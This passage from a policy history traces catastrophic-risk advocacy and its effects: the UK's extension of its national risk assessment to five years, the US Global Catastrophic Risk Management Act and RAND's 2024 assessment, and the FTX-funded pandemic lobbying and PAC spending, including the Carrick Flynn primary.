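| Biosecurity Leadership Council | Promised one in the 2023 Biological Security Strategy | Adopted |
| Screening of all DNA orders | Voluntary guidance for suppliers and buyers (2024) | Adopted in part |

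Ministers were willing to revise a document, start a forum or move officials around, but not to create an independent body that could criticize departments. Cost probably did not decide which proposals failed, since the revised risk assessment, the three lines of defense and the Chief Risk Officer came to only £8.3 million a year. The Treasury's methods also did not change. Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the inquiry, wanted the Treasury to change its approach, and he found something "ominous" in the Framework's promise that it would continue to secure the best value for money.

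The biosecurity council is the government action that most closely matches a request from the Centre. Founders Pledge says the refreshed strategy relied on the Centre's expertise and network, and the government gave its council the name that "Future Proof" had proposed two years earlier. But Ord and colleagues had cited an existing body, the Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, as a model, and officials who knew that body could have arrived at the same idea and a similar name on their own.

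In June 2025 the government announced £1 billion for a network of National Biosecurity Centres, a name close to that of the Centre's other proposal. These are chiefly laboratories, whereas Ord and colleagues had wanted a policy body that would treat biological weapons as a security problem comparable to nuclear ones.

### From two years to five

Founders Pledge says the Centre contributed to extending the NSRA's time horizon from two years to five, which is the change it describes most precisely. Officials have to rate how likely each risk is within a set period. A hazard with a steady 1% chance each year has a 2% chance over two years, about 5% over five and about 18% over twenty. A longer period raises the score of every such hazard, so by itself it does little to change their order.

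The horizon matters most for dangers that are growing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of an engineered pandemic were 0.1% this year and rose by a quarter every year. The chance of one would be 0.2% over two years and 0.8% over five, and the steady hazard would still be about six times as likely over five years. A five-year assessment would therefore rank the engineered pandemic well below the steady hazard, but over twenty years its chance would reach about 30%, making it the more likely of the two. The Centre asked for a horizon of 15 to 25 years for such risks when the Framework came out. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Lord Rees similarly argued that two years was not enough when the threat from engineered pandemics and cyberattacks was rising every year.

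A short horizon also discourages preparation that takes a long time. Arbuthnot gave the example of a power station that the government had rejected ten years earlier because it would take ten years to build. By then it would have been useful in the energy crisis.

For some risks, the estimated yearly likelihood matters as much as the time horizon. Arbuthnot told the Lords that officials had reclassified a severe solar storm from a one-in-100-year to a one-in-200-year event because none had struck for more than a century. This cancels out most of the effect of the longer horizon, because the estimated chance rises only from about 2% over two years to about 2.5% over five.

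The best official evidence of who pressed for the change comes from Neville-Rolfe. She told the Lords that recommendations from the committee had informed the changes to the NSRA, along with a review that the Royal Academy of Engineering completed in September 2021. She was speaking of the changes as a whole, including the one to the horizon, and did not mention the Centre in that passage.

The committee's members also saw a restricted version of the NSRA and twice spoke privately to the minister in charge, first Mordaunt and then her successor Michael Ellis, about how to amend it. Officials may have needed little persuading. In the House of Lords debate, a peer quoted Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser: "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

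The Lords committee noted that the 2017 edition of the public National Risk Register had already given the likelihood of a pandemic over the next five years. The change in 2022 seems to have brought the classified assessment closer to this earlier practice. That makes it easier to believe that officials would have made the change without outside pressure.

The National Preparedness Commission, an independent group under Lord Harris, also wanted reform. It brought in people from business and the emergency services, and commissioned its own review of Britain's emergency planning law, led by a former head of the government's emergency planning secretariat. Harris endorsed "Future Proof" and gave evidence to the Lords committee. Covid-19 did more to bring about reform than any of these groups. The 2017 register gave an estimate of up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease, and by January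 2023 Arbuthnot put the pandemic's toll at 211,000. After an error that large, the government would probably have revised its method to some extent even without the Centre's work.

There is still a reasonable case that the Centre contributed through the committee, since its allies supplied evidence and sat among the members, but there is no way to say how much. Founders Pledge, which recommends the Centre to donors, does not explain what the Centre contributed, and nothing in the official account shows that the horizon would have stayed at two years without the Centre. The limited size of the change is another reason for doubt. The Centre wanted 15 to 25 years for the gravest risks, but the government kept the five-year limit for its main assessment. When a peer pressed Neville-Rolfe on this in 2023, she agreed that the main focus was the next five years and offered to come back to him.

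### Delivery since the Framework

The government carried out some of the Framework quickly. By January 2023 it had appointed a Head of Resilience. In August it published a new National Risk Register covering 89 risks, which EPC Resilience describes as the first edition since 2008 to match the structure and content of the classified assessment. Such openness was one of the Lords committee's main demands. Local planners and companies can now see the worst cases that ministers are planning for.

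Work on the longer term has gone more slowly. The government separated acute risks, such as floods and attacks, from chronic ones, such as climate change and some risks from AI, and began a new process for assessing the chronic ones. Founders Pledge also lists this among the Centre's achievements. The government has paused a linked research project on how trends up to 2050 might affect the risks in the NSRA, according to its *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050*. It published a first Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025 with a new Resilience Action Plan. The analysis partly achieves what the Centre wanted by putting chronic risks on the official record, but a separate document can also make it easier for departments to leave them out of their ordinary planning.

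The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had never planned properly for one that was not influenza. Its recommendations included an independent statutory body to advise the government on preparing for civil emergencies across the United Kingdom. This was similar to what the Centre and the Lords committee had asked for in 2021 and Neville-Rolfe had declined in 2023. The judge who led the inquiry could compel witnesses and documents, so her support carried more weight than another think-tank report would have.

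The earlier record is reason for caution about the newer plans. The 2018 Biological Security Strategy devoted one of its 48 pages to implementation, and a witness told the Lords committee that very little had happened by the time Covid-19 arrived. A national exercise in 2016, Cygnus, had found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. One participant later blamed a "lack of will" to act on its lessons while Brexit occupied ministers. In autumn 2025 the government ran another large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, which will be useful only if departments act on its findings.

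The UK Government (2026), in its first progress report on the Resilience Action Plan, announced a call for views on the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, the law that governs emergency planning. It also reported the appointment of five Chief Resilience Officers. These officers are part of a trial program for local resilience forums, the groups in which councils, police and other emergency services plan together, and they have no authority over ministers. Their role differs from the similarly titled post the Centre had been asking for since 2021.

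## The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as S.4488 on 23 June 2022. They proposed that the US government look 30 years ahead for risks. That same year, the British government extended the period covered by its main risk assessment from two years to five. President Biden signed a much-altered version of the US bill on 23 December 2022.

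The bill's sponsors led the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which would decide whether the bill went any further. Peters was the chair and Portman the senior Republican. The committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). On 3 August it approved the bill by voice vote with six Democrats and four Republicans present, according to its written report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

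Portman argued in the press release *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared* that Covid-19 had exposed the country's lack of preparation for deadly risks, such as new diseases and runaway AI. The senators also claimed that the bill would help counter the abuse of AI. This was exaggerated, because the bill restricted no technology and only listed "emerging technologies" among the dangers officials should assess.

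The committee's written report relied on two publications. One was *Global Trends 2040*, by the National Intelligence Council, which advises the head of US intelligence. The other was a 2021 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, which had worked with the Oxford researchers on their 2016 report. The second citation shows that research from the advocates' circle had reached the Senate, but not who brought it there.

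In the House, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, and Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R.8574, on 28 July. It went to two committees, and CongressDocket's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* lists no action after a referral to a subcommittee the next day.

### How it got into a defense act

Neither bill ever had its own floor vote. Most bills that a Senate committee approves die for lack of time, because a single senator can object to passing a bill without debate, and overcoming the objection can take days that party leaders would rather spend on other business. The main way around this is to add the bill to the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, and leaders of both parties treat it as must-pass legislation. Committee chairs therefore ask the act's negotiators to include small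 bills that both parties on the relevant committee accept. A senator who dislikes one of these bills can hardly stop it without voting against the whole act, including military pay.

Portman also had a deadline. He was retiring, and all unfinished bills would lapse when that Congress ended in January 2023.

The Congressional Record (2022) for 11 October includes the act's text as one subtitle of a very long Senate document, apparently a proposed replacement for the defense bill. The House passed the final defense act on 8 December as H.R.7776, which had started out as a bill on water projects. Peters filed the committee's report on S.4488 five days after the House had approved its substance, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*. The Senate passed the defense act on 15 December, and it became Public Law 117-263. The catastrophic risk provisions are Subtitle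 A of Title LXXIII in Division G.

The act's passage by this route is weak evidence that Congress supported it, because members were voting on military policy and probably few knew that the subtitle was there. This route also let the negotiators rewrite the text in private.

### What changed between the bill and the law

The sponsors' original text, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), assigned the work to the President, but the law in the U.S. Code assigns it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA.

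| Subject | Bill as introduced, June 2022 | Law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The President, through a new interagency committee with a White House co-chair | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator, in coordination with 16 other parts of government |
| Risk report to Congress | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Estimate of total risk over 30 years | Yes | Yes |
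| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | Over 30 years | Over 10 years |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | No |
| Report on keeping the government running after a catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Plan for meeting civilians' needs | A strategy from the President | An annex to each of the main federal disaster plans |

In committee, the sponsors gained a requirement to repeat the assessment every ten years. The version the committee approved in August still included the President's interagency committee, so the change of leadership came later. The published committee report does not explain that change because it describes the August version.

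Moving the lead role from a White House official to the head of FEMA probably made the law weaker. A White House official can call a meeting that cabinet departments will attend, but the head of FEMA has no authority over the Pentagon or the Department of Energy, both of which know far more than FEMA about nuclear war. However, Congress can summon the head of FEMA to explain a missed deadline, while White House staff often refuse to testify.

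The list of partners also changed. The law leaves out the Director of National Intelligence and the National Intelligence Council, although the committee had cited the council's work as a reason for the bill. It also leaves out the Federal Reserve and adds the Department of Transportation.

The law loosened some of the original bill's definitions. In the bill, a "catastrophic incident" had to destroy or disrupt several levels of critical infrastructure badly enough to threaten the country's civilian population. Under the law, it can be any disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage in "an area", which is close to the definition FEMA has used since Congress reformed the agency after Hurricane Katrina. A severe hurricane could qualify, so FEMA could satisfy much of the law with plans for familiar disasters.

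The law imposes several duties:

- Within a year, and then every ten years, the department must send four congressional committees an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk. It must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences.
- The same report must list potential threats comprehensively, even very unlikely ones, and analyze the most worrying ones individually. For these it must estimate likelihood and consequences "where reasonably feasible and credible". The clause on total risk contains no such exception.
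- The department must add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the documents that set out how federal agencies work together in a disaster. The annex must explain how the government would provide food, water, shelter and other basic needs after a catastrophe, and how it would encourage people not to rely on government relief.
- The department must then lead an exercise to test this strategy and revise the strategy in light of the results.

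The annex takes an all-hazards approach, which means planning for consequences that many kinds of disaster share. People need clean water whether a war or a volcano has cut off the supply. The original bill required planners to assume that state and local governments were largely incapacitated and that the armed forces could not help much, a far worse situation than FEMA normally faces.

The sections on the assessment and the annex provide no funding. The Congressional Budget Office found that the committee's version of the bill would have almost no effect on revenue or mandatory spending, but did not estimate what agencies would have to spend to carry it out.

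### Who pressed for it

Federal disclosure filings are the best evidence of paid lobbying. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* lists two bills, S.4488 and H.R.8574, and four lobbyists for that group. Three of the lobbyists had useful government experience. Natalie Enclade had run FEMA's office for individual and community preparedness and had been on loan to the Senate homeland security committee. Ryan Berger had been deputy chief of staff to Senator Joni Ernst, a member of the committee that writes the defense act. Andy Keiser had been chief of staff to Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican who once chaired the House Intelligence Committee.

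In an August 2022 op-ed for the trade publication Breaking Defense, Rogers and Brad Carson urged Congress to pass the bill. Carson, a former Democratic congressman and under secretary of the Army, later led advocacy groups on AI policy. The two men wrote that various agencies already tracked asteroids, prepared for pandemics or negotiated over weapons, but that nobody had ever assessed all these risks together. They presented the bill as a defense measure that would help the Pentagon set priorities. The op-ed lists their former posts but no connection with the Action Fund. Keiser's past work for Rogers suggests that the op-ed and the lobbying may have been parts of one campaign, but does not prove it.

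The Action Fund's donors are not publicly known. Lobbying filings list the client and its lobbyists but generally not the client's donors. If the group was a 501(c)(4), as its name suggests, it did not have to publish their names. Donors close to effective altruism are an obvious possibility, since few others were funding work on this subject in 2022, but nothing in the filings connects them to the group.

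Humanity Forward, which Andrew Yang founded after his 2020 presidential campaign, also worked on catastrophic risk in Washington, but there is less evidence that it lobbied for this bill. Its page *Global Catastrophic Risk* says only that the group was "exploring work" with Congress, and does not mention the Act. The page quotes a count of 12,705 nuclear warheads that the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI published in June 2022, so it was updated around the time Portman and Peters introduced the bill, or later.

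The Federation of American Scientists publicly endorsed the bill but misnamed it the Global Catastrophic Risk *Preparedness* Act. The advocacy for the bill was small compared with Guarding Against Pandemics' push for pandemic funding in the same Congress.

It is hard to judge how much the lobbyists contributed. Portman and Peters could put their own bill on their committee's agenda, and they had a strong claim on the defense negotiators' attention because they spoke for both parties. An outside group may still have suggested the idea, supplied draft text or found the sponsors in the House. The filings show that someone paid for work on both bills, but not what the work achieved. The final text lacks one of Carson and Rogers's two requests, a review of whether the government could keep operating after a catastrophe.

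### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security's science office and FEMA assigned the risk assessment to RAND, a policy research institute that runs a research center for the department. RAND announced the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), in a newsletter of 31 October 2024, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, ten months after the law's deadline.

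RAND's report is not quite the one that the law requires. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) describes it as the department's first assessment under the Act, but RAND states that the results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. Founders Pledge calls RAND's report the basis for a separate report that the department would send to Congress.

Willis and colleagues covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. These are the examples in the law's definition of a threat, except that the researchers covered AI and synthetic biology in place of "emerging technologies". They discussed synthetic biology under pandemics.

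The researchers searched databases for unclassified studies and summarized them. For each hazard, they asked how it could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how good the evidence was, whether the risk would change in the next decade and what governments could do about it. The consequences they considered were deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of what they call human capability, which includes health and control over one's surroundings. They wanted to include disasters that kill relatively few people but bring down governments.

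Their main conclusion was that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably continue to over the next decade. They named four causes that affect all the hazards: the pace of technological change, weak international governance, failures of human development, and the way one hazard can make another worse.

| Hazard | What Willis and colleagues say about likelihood | Trend over the next decade |
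|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Constant |
| Asteroid or comet | An impact with global effects about every 10 million years | Constant or falling |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Climate change | Less than 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Pandemic | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little evidence on engineered ones or laboratory accidents | Rising |
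| AI | Deeply uncertain | Rising in their table, though they write elsewhere that it is hard to tell |

In the chapter on AI, Willis and colleagues wrote that they thought AI would mostly worsen other dangers, for instance by feeding false warnings to people in charge of nuclear weapons. They found no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humans in the next 30 years. To support that claim they cited one work on whether AI could be conscious and another on whether language models really gain new abilities suddenly, neither of which is a forecast. They also reported a survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from AI, and a study in which 80 participants estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

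Willis and colleagues did not give the estimate of total risk over 30 years that the law called for, or a comprehensive list of threats. They did not assess solar flares, which the senators had named in their press release. Their forecasts for the next decade give a direction but no number, although the law called for a quantitative forecast as well as a qualitative one.

They said they avoided probabilities because the evidence was sparse, and asking experts to fill the gaps would not help much with risks that are new or poorly understood. They also thought ranking six such different hazards by a single number would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they described how each catastrophe could unfold so that officials could see where to intervene.

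Their own figures show that a total would have given Congress little information. If a supereruption happens about every 15,000 years, the chance of one in the next 30 years is about 0.2%. For a large asteroid, the chance is about three in a million. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, an 80% chance over a century is equivalent to about 38% over 30 years. Nuclear war alone could therefore put the total anywhere from close to zero to over a third, depending on which expert's estimate is used, and some nuclear wars would not be global catastrophes.

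Still, Congress had asked for expert estimates, knowing they would be uncertain. Willis and colleagues reported several and could have converted them to a common 30-year scale, giving the range and the reasons for disagreement. Members of Congress would then have seen that the total depended far more on their view of nuclear war than on anything known about volcanoes or asteroids.

Willis and colleagues recommend, in general terms, that the United States and other countries include global catastrophic risks in their risk management, pay for coordinated research, talk to each other more, and make plans where the evidence is good enough.

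The influence of the advocates' academic circle is easier to trace here than that of lobbyists. Willis and colleagues took their definition of existential risk from the law but discussed Bostrom's and Ord's definitions at length. They cited Haydn Belfield, who had helped the parliamentary group in Westminster, on how a civilization collapses. They also cited work by Seth Baum and by Maxime Stauffer of the Simon Institute.

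### Global Shield and the claim of credit

Global Shield's co-founder and policy director, Rumtin Sepasspour, had been a policy officer in the Australian prime minister's department and an intelligence analyst in the country's defense department, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Rumtin Sepasspour*. Six members of Founders Pledge and its catastrophic risk fund together gave $550,000 to launch the group in 2023.

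Much of Global Shield's early American work was about getting the 2022 law carried out. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* says that Global Shield held a meeting in September 2024 in which members of Congress discussed the law with representatives of FEMA and RAND. It correctly adds that RAND published its assessment "after the summit". A Founders Pledge fundraising appeal, *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, makes the much stronger claim that Global Shield "has already driven Congressional action" and that this led to RAND's assessment.

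The claim is wrong as stated. Congress required the assessment in December 2022, before Global Shield existed, and Willis and colleagues give the law as the reason for their work. The government's order for the study is numbered 70RSAT23FR0000099. The two digits after the office code in a federal contract number are the fiscal year, so the department ordered the work by the end of September 2023, about a year before Global Shield's meeting. RAND could not have researched, reviewed and published a report of more than 200 pages in the few weeks after the meeting. Willis and colleagues also do not thank Global Shield by name, although they add that they owe thanks to many people they do not name.

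The appeal may simply be careless. It describes the fund's focus as clean energy and the conversion of Chinese coal plants, text that seems to come from a different appeal. Global Shield could still have done something useful in 2024, such as reminding FEMA that a report to Congress was overdue. That would be a smaller achievement, and donors would need evidence for it.

Founders Pledge also credits Global Shield with helping to persuade Congress to order a new review of plans for keeping the government running in an emergency. Neither page names the law, so the claim is hard to check. It is more plausible than the claim about RAND because the negotiators had dropped a similar review from the 2022 bill, so an advocate who knew the bill's history would have known what to ask for.

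### Carrying out the law while FEMA shrinks

President Trump has since called for eliminating FEMA, the agency responsible for much of this, in its current form, and in January 2025 he created a FEMA Review Council. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the council's chairs were Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem, who generally agreed with Trump, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The council's report was due in December 2025. Trump moved the deadline to March 2026, and then a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security left the report's status uncertain, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Shutdown Puts High-Profile Report on FEMA in Limbo* (2026).

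The council had made its final recommendations by May 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, they covered matters such as when the federal government should declare a major disaster, emergency housing and grants to states, and the council wanted to phase them in over two to three years. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *FEMA Reform Proposal Signals Major Shift in Disaster Policy* linked the plans to further cuts in the federal workforce. The public argument has mostly been about who should pay after floods and hurricanes, so officials have little reason to spend scarce staff time on supervolcanoes.

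A House committee has voted 57 to 3 to approve a different reform, the FEMA Act of 2025, which would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security and make it an independent agency. Congress would then have to decide who takes over the duties that the 2022 law gives jointly to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator. Another partner named in the law, the US Agency for International Development, closed in 2025.

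It is unclear whether the department has written the annexes or held the exercise. The legal duty remains. PolicyRisk's *Report Required*, a copy of the relevant section of the U.S. Code last updated in September 2026, still has the original deadline and the ten-year interval, which would make the next assessment due in December 2033. That is a long time to leave a 2024 judgment about AI unrevised, though ten years may be a reasonable interval for volcanoes.

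## Guarding Against Pandemics and the FTX money

The 2022 law on catastrophic risk gave FEMA new duties but no money. During the same Congress, Guarding Against Pandemics lobbied for about $30 billion. Its main donor also paid for most of an $11.4 million advertising campaign in one Oregon primary. That campaign cost more than Open Philanthropy gave the biodefense panel in five years.

Gabe Bankman-Fried started Guarding Against Pandemics while he was a junior aide to Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, according to *Gabe Bankman-Fried*, a critical profile on the conservative site InfluenceWatch that draws largely on newspaper reports. His brother Sam, the founder of FTX, paid for the group. The American Prospect reported that one of its goals was for the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak.

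### How the parts fitted together

The brothers and their colleagues worked through four separate bodies.

| Body | Legal form | Led by | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding Against Pandemics | 501(c)(4) | Gabe Bankman-Fried | Mainly Sam Bankman-Fried and his companies | Lobbying, issue advertising, endorsing candidates |
| The group's own PAC | Ordinary political committee | Guarding Against Pandemics | Individuals, up to $5,000 a year each | Direct gifts to candidates of both parties |
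| Protect Our Future | Hybrid PAC | Michael Sadowsky | $28.5 million, about $27 million of it from Sam | Advertising in Democratic House primaries |
| American Dream Federal Action | Hybrid PAC | Ryan Salame | About $15 million by August 2022, all in Salame's name | Advertising for Republicans |

Sam's fortune was of little use to the group's own PAC because of the $5,000 cap, so in October 2021 the group asked supporters of effective altruism for small donations. It told them its lobbying was already well funded.

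Protect Our Future registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in January 2022. It was legally separate from Guarding Against Pandemics, but Sadowsky had been a strategist there. Protect Our Future's spokesman, Mike Levine, told FactCheck.org that it took the lobbying group's endorsements "into account" and then decided for itself where to spend. FactCheck.org's profile, *Protect Our Future PAC*, adds that by July 2022 the PAC had not used its right to give directly to candidates. So in practice, the PAC spent Sam's money on advertisements after Gabe's group had vetted the candidates.

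Press accounts disagree about how much of that money came from Sam. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac* reproduces the FEC filings, which show that the PAC raised $28,530,613 and spent $28,196,146 in 2022. FactCheck.org put Sam's share at $23 million. D'Abrosca, a reporter for the conservative Star News Network, listed gifts of $9 million in February, $4 million in March, $10 million in April and $4 million in June, which add up to $27 million. The first three gifts add up to $23 million, so FactCheck.org probably missed the June gift. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, gave another $1 million. All other donors gave about half a million dollars in total.

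Salame, who helped run an FTX subsidiary, set up the Republican counterpart that spring. He told the *Washington Examiner* that Covid-19 had shown the country was unprepared for pandemics. According to FactCheck.org's *American Dream Federal Action*, his committee had spent about $12.6 million on 15 Republicans by the autumn, and 13 of them reached the general election. Some choices fit the committee's stated purpose, such as Rodney Davis of Illinois, who received $2.4 million in support and had written a bill to set up a commission on the pandemic response. The roughly $3 million spent on three candidates who had spoken out against Covid-19 restrictions is harder to reconcile with that purpose.

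### The request for $30 billion

In 2021 the Biden administration proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness as part of Build Back Better, its package of social and climate spending. This was to be the first payment toward a plan costing $65 billion over seven to ten years. That summer, Democratic negotiators considered cutting the $30 billion to as little as $5 billion, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*. Gabe told Common Dreams (2021) that having to fight for the money after Covid-19 "defies belief". His group ran advertisements in the home states of Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, two Democrats whose votes the party needed in an evenly divided Senate.

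The White House lowered its request to $15 billion in September. By the time negotiators had shrunk the package from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, they had cut preparedness funding by two-thirds, to $10 billion (The Hill, *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*). Other published totals are larger because they include ordinary public health work. In *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021), the health policy research organization KFF counted $51.8 billion for both purposes in the first version of the bill.

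Guarding Against Pandemics then signed a joint letter asking the Senate for at least $16 billion. Big Cities Health Coalition's *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion* lists the other signatories, who included microbiologists, public health laboratories and biotechnology companies, so the request had support well outside effective altruism. The House passed the package in November 2021, but Manchin announced in December that he would vote against it, and the Senate never passed it. In August 2022, Democrats enacted the smaller Inflation Reduction Act, which dealt mainly with climate, drug prices and taxes and contained no comparable sum for pandemics.

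Manchin objected to the cost of the whole package, and a group lobbying for one item in it could do little about that. Preparedness also competed with paid leave and pre-kindergarten places, which millions of parents could expect to use. The sponsors of the catastrophic risk act avoided both problems by asking for a plan instead of funding.

The group expanded anyway, hiring 26 lobbyists and spending over $1 million on lobbying in 2022, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites the *Washington Post*. The group also bought a $3.3 million townhouse near the Capitol, where it held separate receptions for Republicans and Democrats a week before the midterm elections. By that time Congress had stalled on a smaller request, $10 billion for Covid-19 itself. Bloomberg Government's *HEALTH CARE BRIEFING* reported that the delay had shaken drug companies' confidence that the government would keep buying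 new medicines for pandemics.

### The California initiative

California lets citizens put a law to voters, which offered a way around Congress. The group had already tried this in Denver in 2021, when it spent over $500,000 supporting a measure to raise the marijuana sales tax and use the proceeds for pandemic research. Voters rejected it that November.

The California measure was far larger. The brothers recruited Max Henderson, a former Google executive, and Anna Maybach Sullivan, a former medical researcher, who filed it in September 2021. It would have added a 0.75% tax on personal income above $5 million for ten years. State analysts expected it to raise $500 million to $1.5 billion a year, or $5 billion to $15 billion over the decade. The upper estimate exceeded the $10 billion left in the federal bill. Half the money would have gone to a new California Institute for Pandemic Prevention,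 a quarter to public health programs and a quarter to school buildings.

Ballotpedia's *California Pandemic Early Detection and Prevention Institute Initiative (2024)* describes the institute's main task as paying for metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted Britain to offer a prize for the same technique.

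Almost all of the campaign's $22.3 million came from two donors. Guarding Against Pandemics gave $12 million, which it had received from Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and Open Philanthropy's political arm gave about $10.3 million. The campaign spent the money mostly on collecting signatures and on consultants. It submitted 1,531,899 signatures, of which election officials estimated 1,111,665 were valid, more than the 997,139 required. Spending $22 million for a chance at $5 billion or more could be reasonable even if success was unlikely, although the backers still had to find tens of millions for advertising.

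Governor Gavin Newsom, who was running for re-election, did not want a tax increase on the same ballot. *The Last Trace of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Political Ambitions* (*Politico Magazine*, 2024) reports that he told the campaign this through an intermediary, and that its backers agreed to wait until 2024. KFF Health News' *California’s Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year* reports that they deliberately missed the 30 June deadline by a day. Ballotpedia says only that officials had not finished checking the signatures in time. Both accounts can be true, because a campaign can deliberately miss the deadline by submitting its signatures late.

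FTX collapsed four months later. Open Philanthropy declined to pay for a 2024 campaign, and by November 2023 the committee had $78.56 left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What’s the fate of California’s pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023). The medical organizations that had endorsed the measure gave nothing. State law allowed only the official proponents to withdraw it, and Maybach Sullivan was no longer involved, so the decision was Henderson's.

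He reached an agreement with Newsom in June 2024, after a campaign that had lasted nearly three years and cost $22 million. The California Governor's Office's *California to focus on pandemic preparedness and prevention through precision medicine research* (2024) sets out the terms. The state would widen a small medical research program, the California Initiative to Advance Precision Medicine, to include technologies for preventing pandemics, and move it into the state's health agency. In return, the proponents would withdraw the tax initiative. The agreement included no additional funding (Los Angeles Times' *Deals would pull pandemic preparedness, children’s health measures from November ballot* (2024)). The California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Provide Funding for Pandemic Detection and Prevention* (2024) confirmed the withdrawal on 27 June.

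### Carrick Flynn and Oregon's 6th district

Protect Our Future spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate for a new House seat south of Portland. Flynn had grown up in Oregon, studied law at Yale and worked on AI policy. He said pandemic prevention was his first priority. The PAC filed its registration on 18 January 2022, and his campaign filed its own three days later.

FEC records show that the PAC began buying airtime for Flynn on 22 February. It had spent $5.8 million by 6 April, according to Willamette Week's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022), and $10.2 million by 4 May, according to its own report to the FEC. One television purchase, on 3 May, cost $1,324,385, which was more than the $1,147,786 that Flynn's campaign raised in total, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*. FEC records also show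 that the PAC spent $935,705 on negative advertising against his main rival, the state representative Andrea Salinas, between 11 and 14 May, in the last week before the vote. FactCheck.org found that she was the only Democrat it spent money against.

The final figures, in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, are $10,452,690 for Flynn and $935,705 against Salinas, out of $24,246,046 on all races. Most of the differences in press reports come from what reporters added together:

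- Reports of about $10.5 million count only the support for Flynn. Reports of $11 million or more usually add the attacks on Salinas, which bring the total to about $11.39 million.
- The Hill's *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID* reported more than $22 million in all shortly before the primary, nearly two-thirds of it for Flynn. Both figures are too high. The PAC's monthly reports show total spending of $21.2 million by the end of May, including overheads, and the reporter may have counted amended notices twice.
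- House Majority PAC, which is close to the Democratic leadership in the House, also backed Flynn. Its $2.5 million total for the district in ProPublica's *Oregon’s 6th District House Race* includes the autumn campaign against the Republican nominee, so it should not be added to what Flynn received.

Salinas won on 17 May with about 37% of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18%, or some 13,000 votes, so the PAC had spent roughly $800 for each vote he received.

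Local Democrats had objected from the start. In March the campaign of another candidate, Matt West, asked the FEC to investigate whether Flynn had secretly supplied the PAC with film footage, which would have broken the rule that the PAC's spending must be independent of his campaign. Flynn's campaign denied it and gave evidence to Willamette Week (*Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon’s New Seat* (2022)). House Majority PAC's involvement caused more anger because the group exists to beat Republicans. In the East Oregonian's *Oregon congressional candidate has attracted $6M from national PACs* (2022), one critic asked why it would "put their thumb on the scale" in a crowded field. Gustavo Guerrero, vice chair of the Democratic Party in Yamhill County, pointed out that many of the other candidates were people of color. Salinas accused an "out-of-state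 billionaire" of trying to buy the seat, and said Flynn had not even voted for Biden.

The advertising probably won Flynn votes, since few people in the district had heard of him in January, but it also made the source of the money a main subject of the campaign. Nobody can say which effect was larger without polling on why people voted the way they did. The harm to the cause is clearer, because Salinas won the seat in November and advocates of pandemic preparedness would now need the vote of a member of Congress they had just spent nearly a million dollars attacking.

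Most of the PAC's other candidates won. It spent about $1.9 million on Lucy McBath, an incumbent in Georgia, and about $1.4 million on Jasmine Crockett in Texas, and both won their primaries. The Hill noted that the PAC's candidates were all running in safe Democratic seats, so winning the primary nearly guaranteed a place in Congress. Many of them might well have won anyway, so the PAC's high success rate is weak evidence of what its money achieved.

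### Whether the cause served FTX's business

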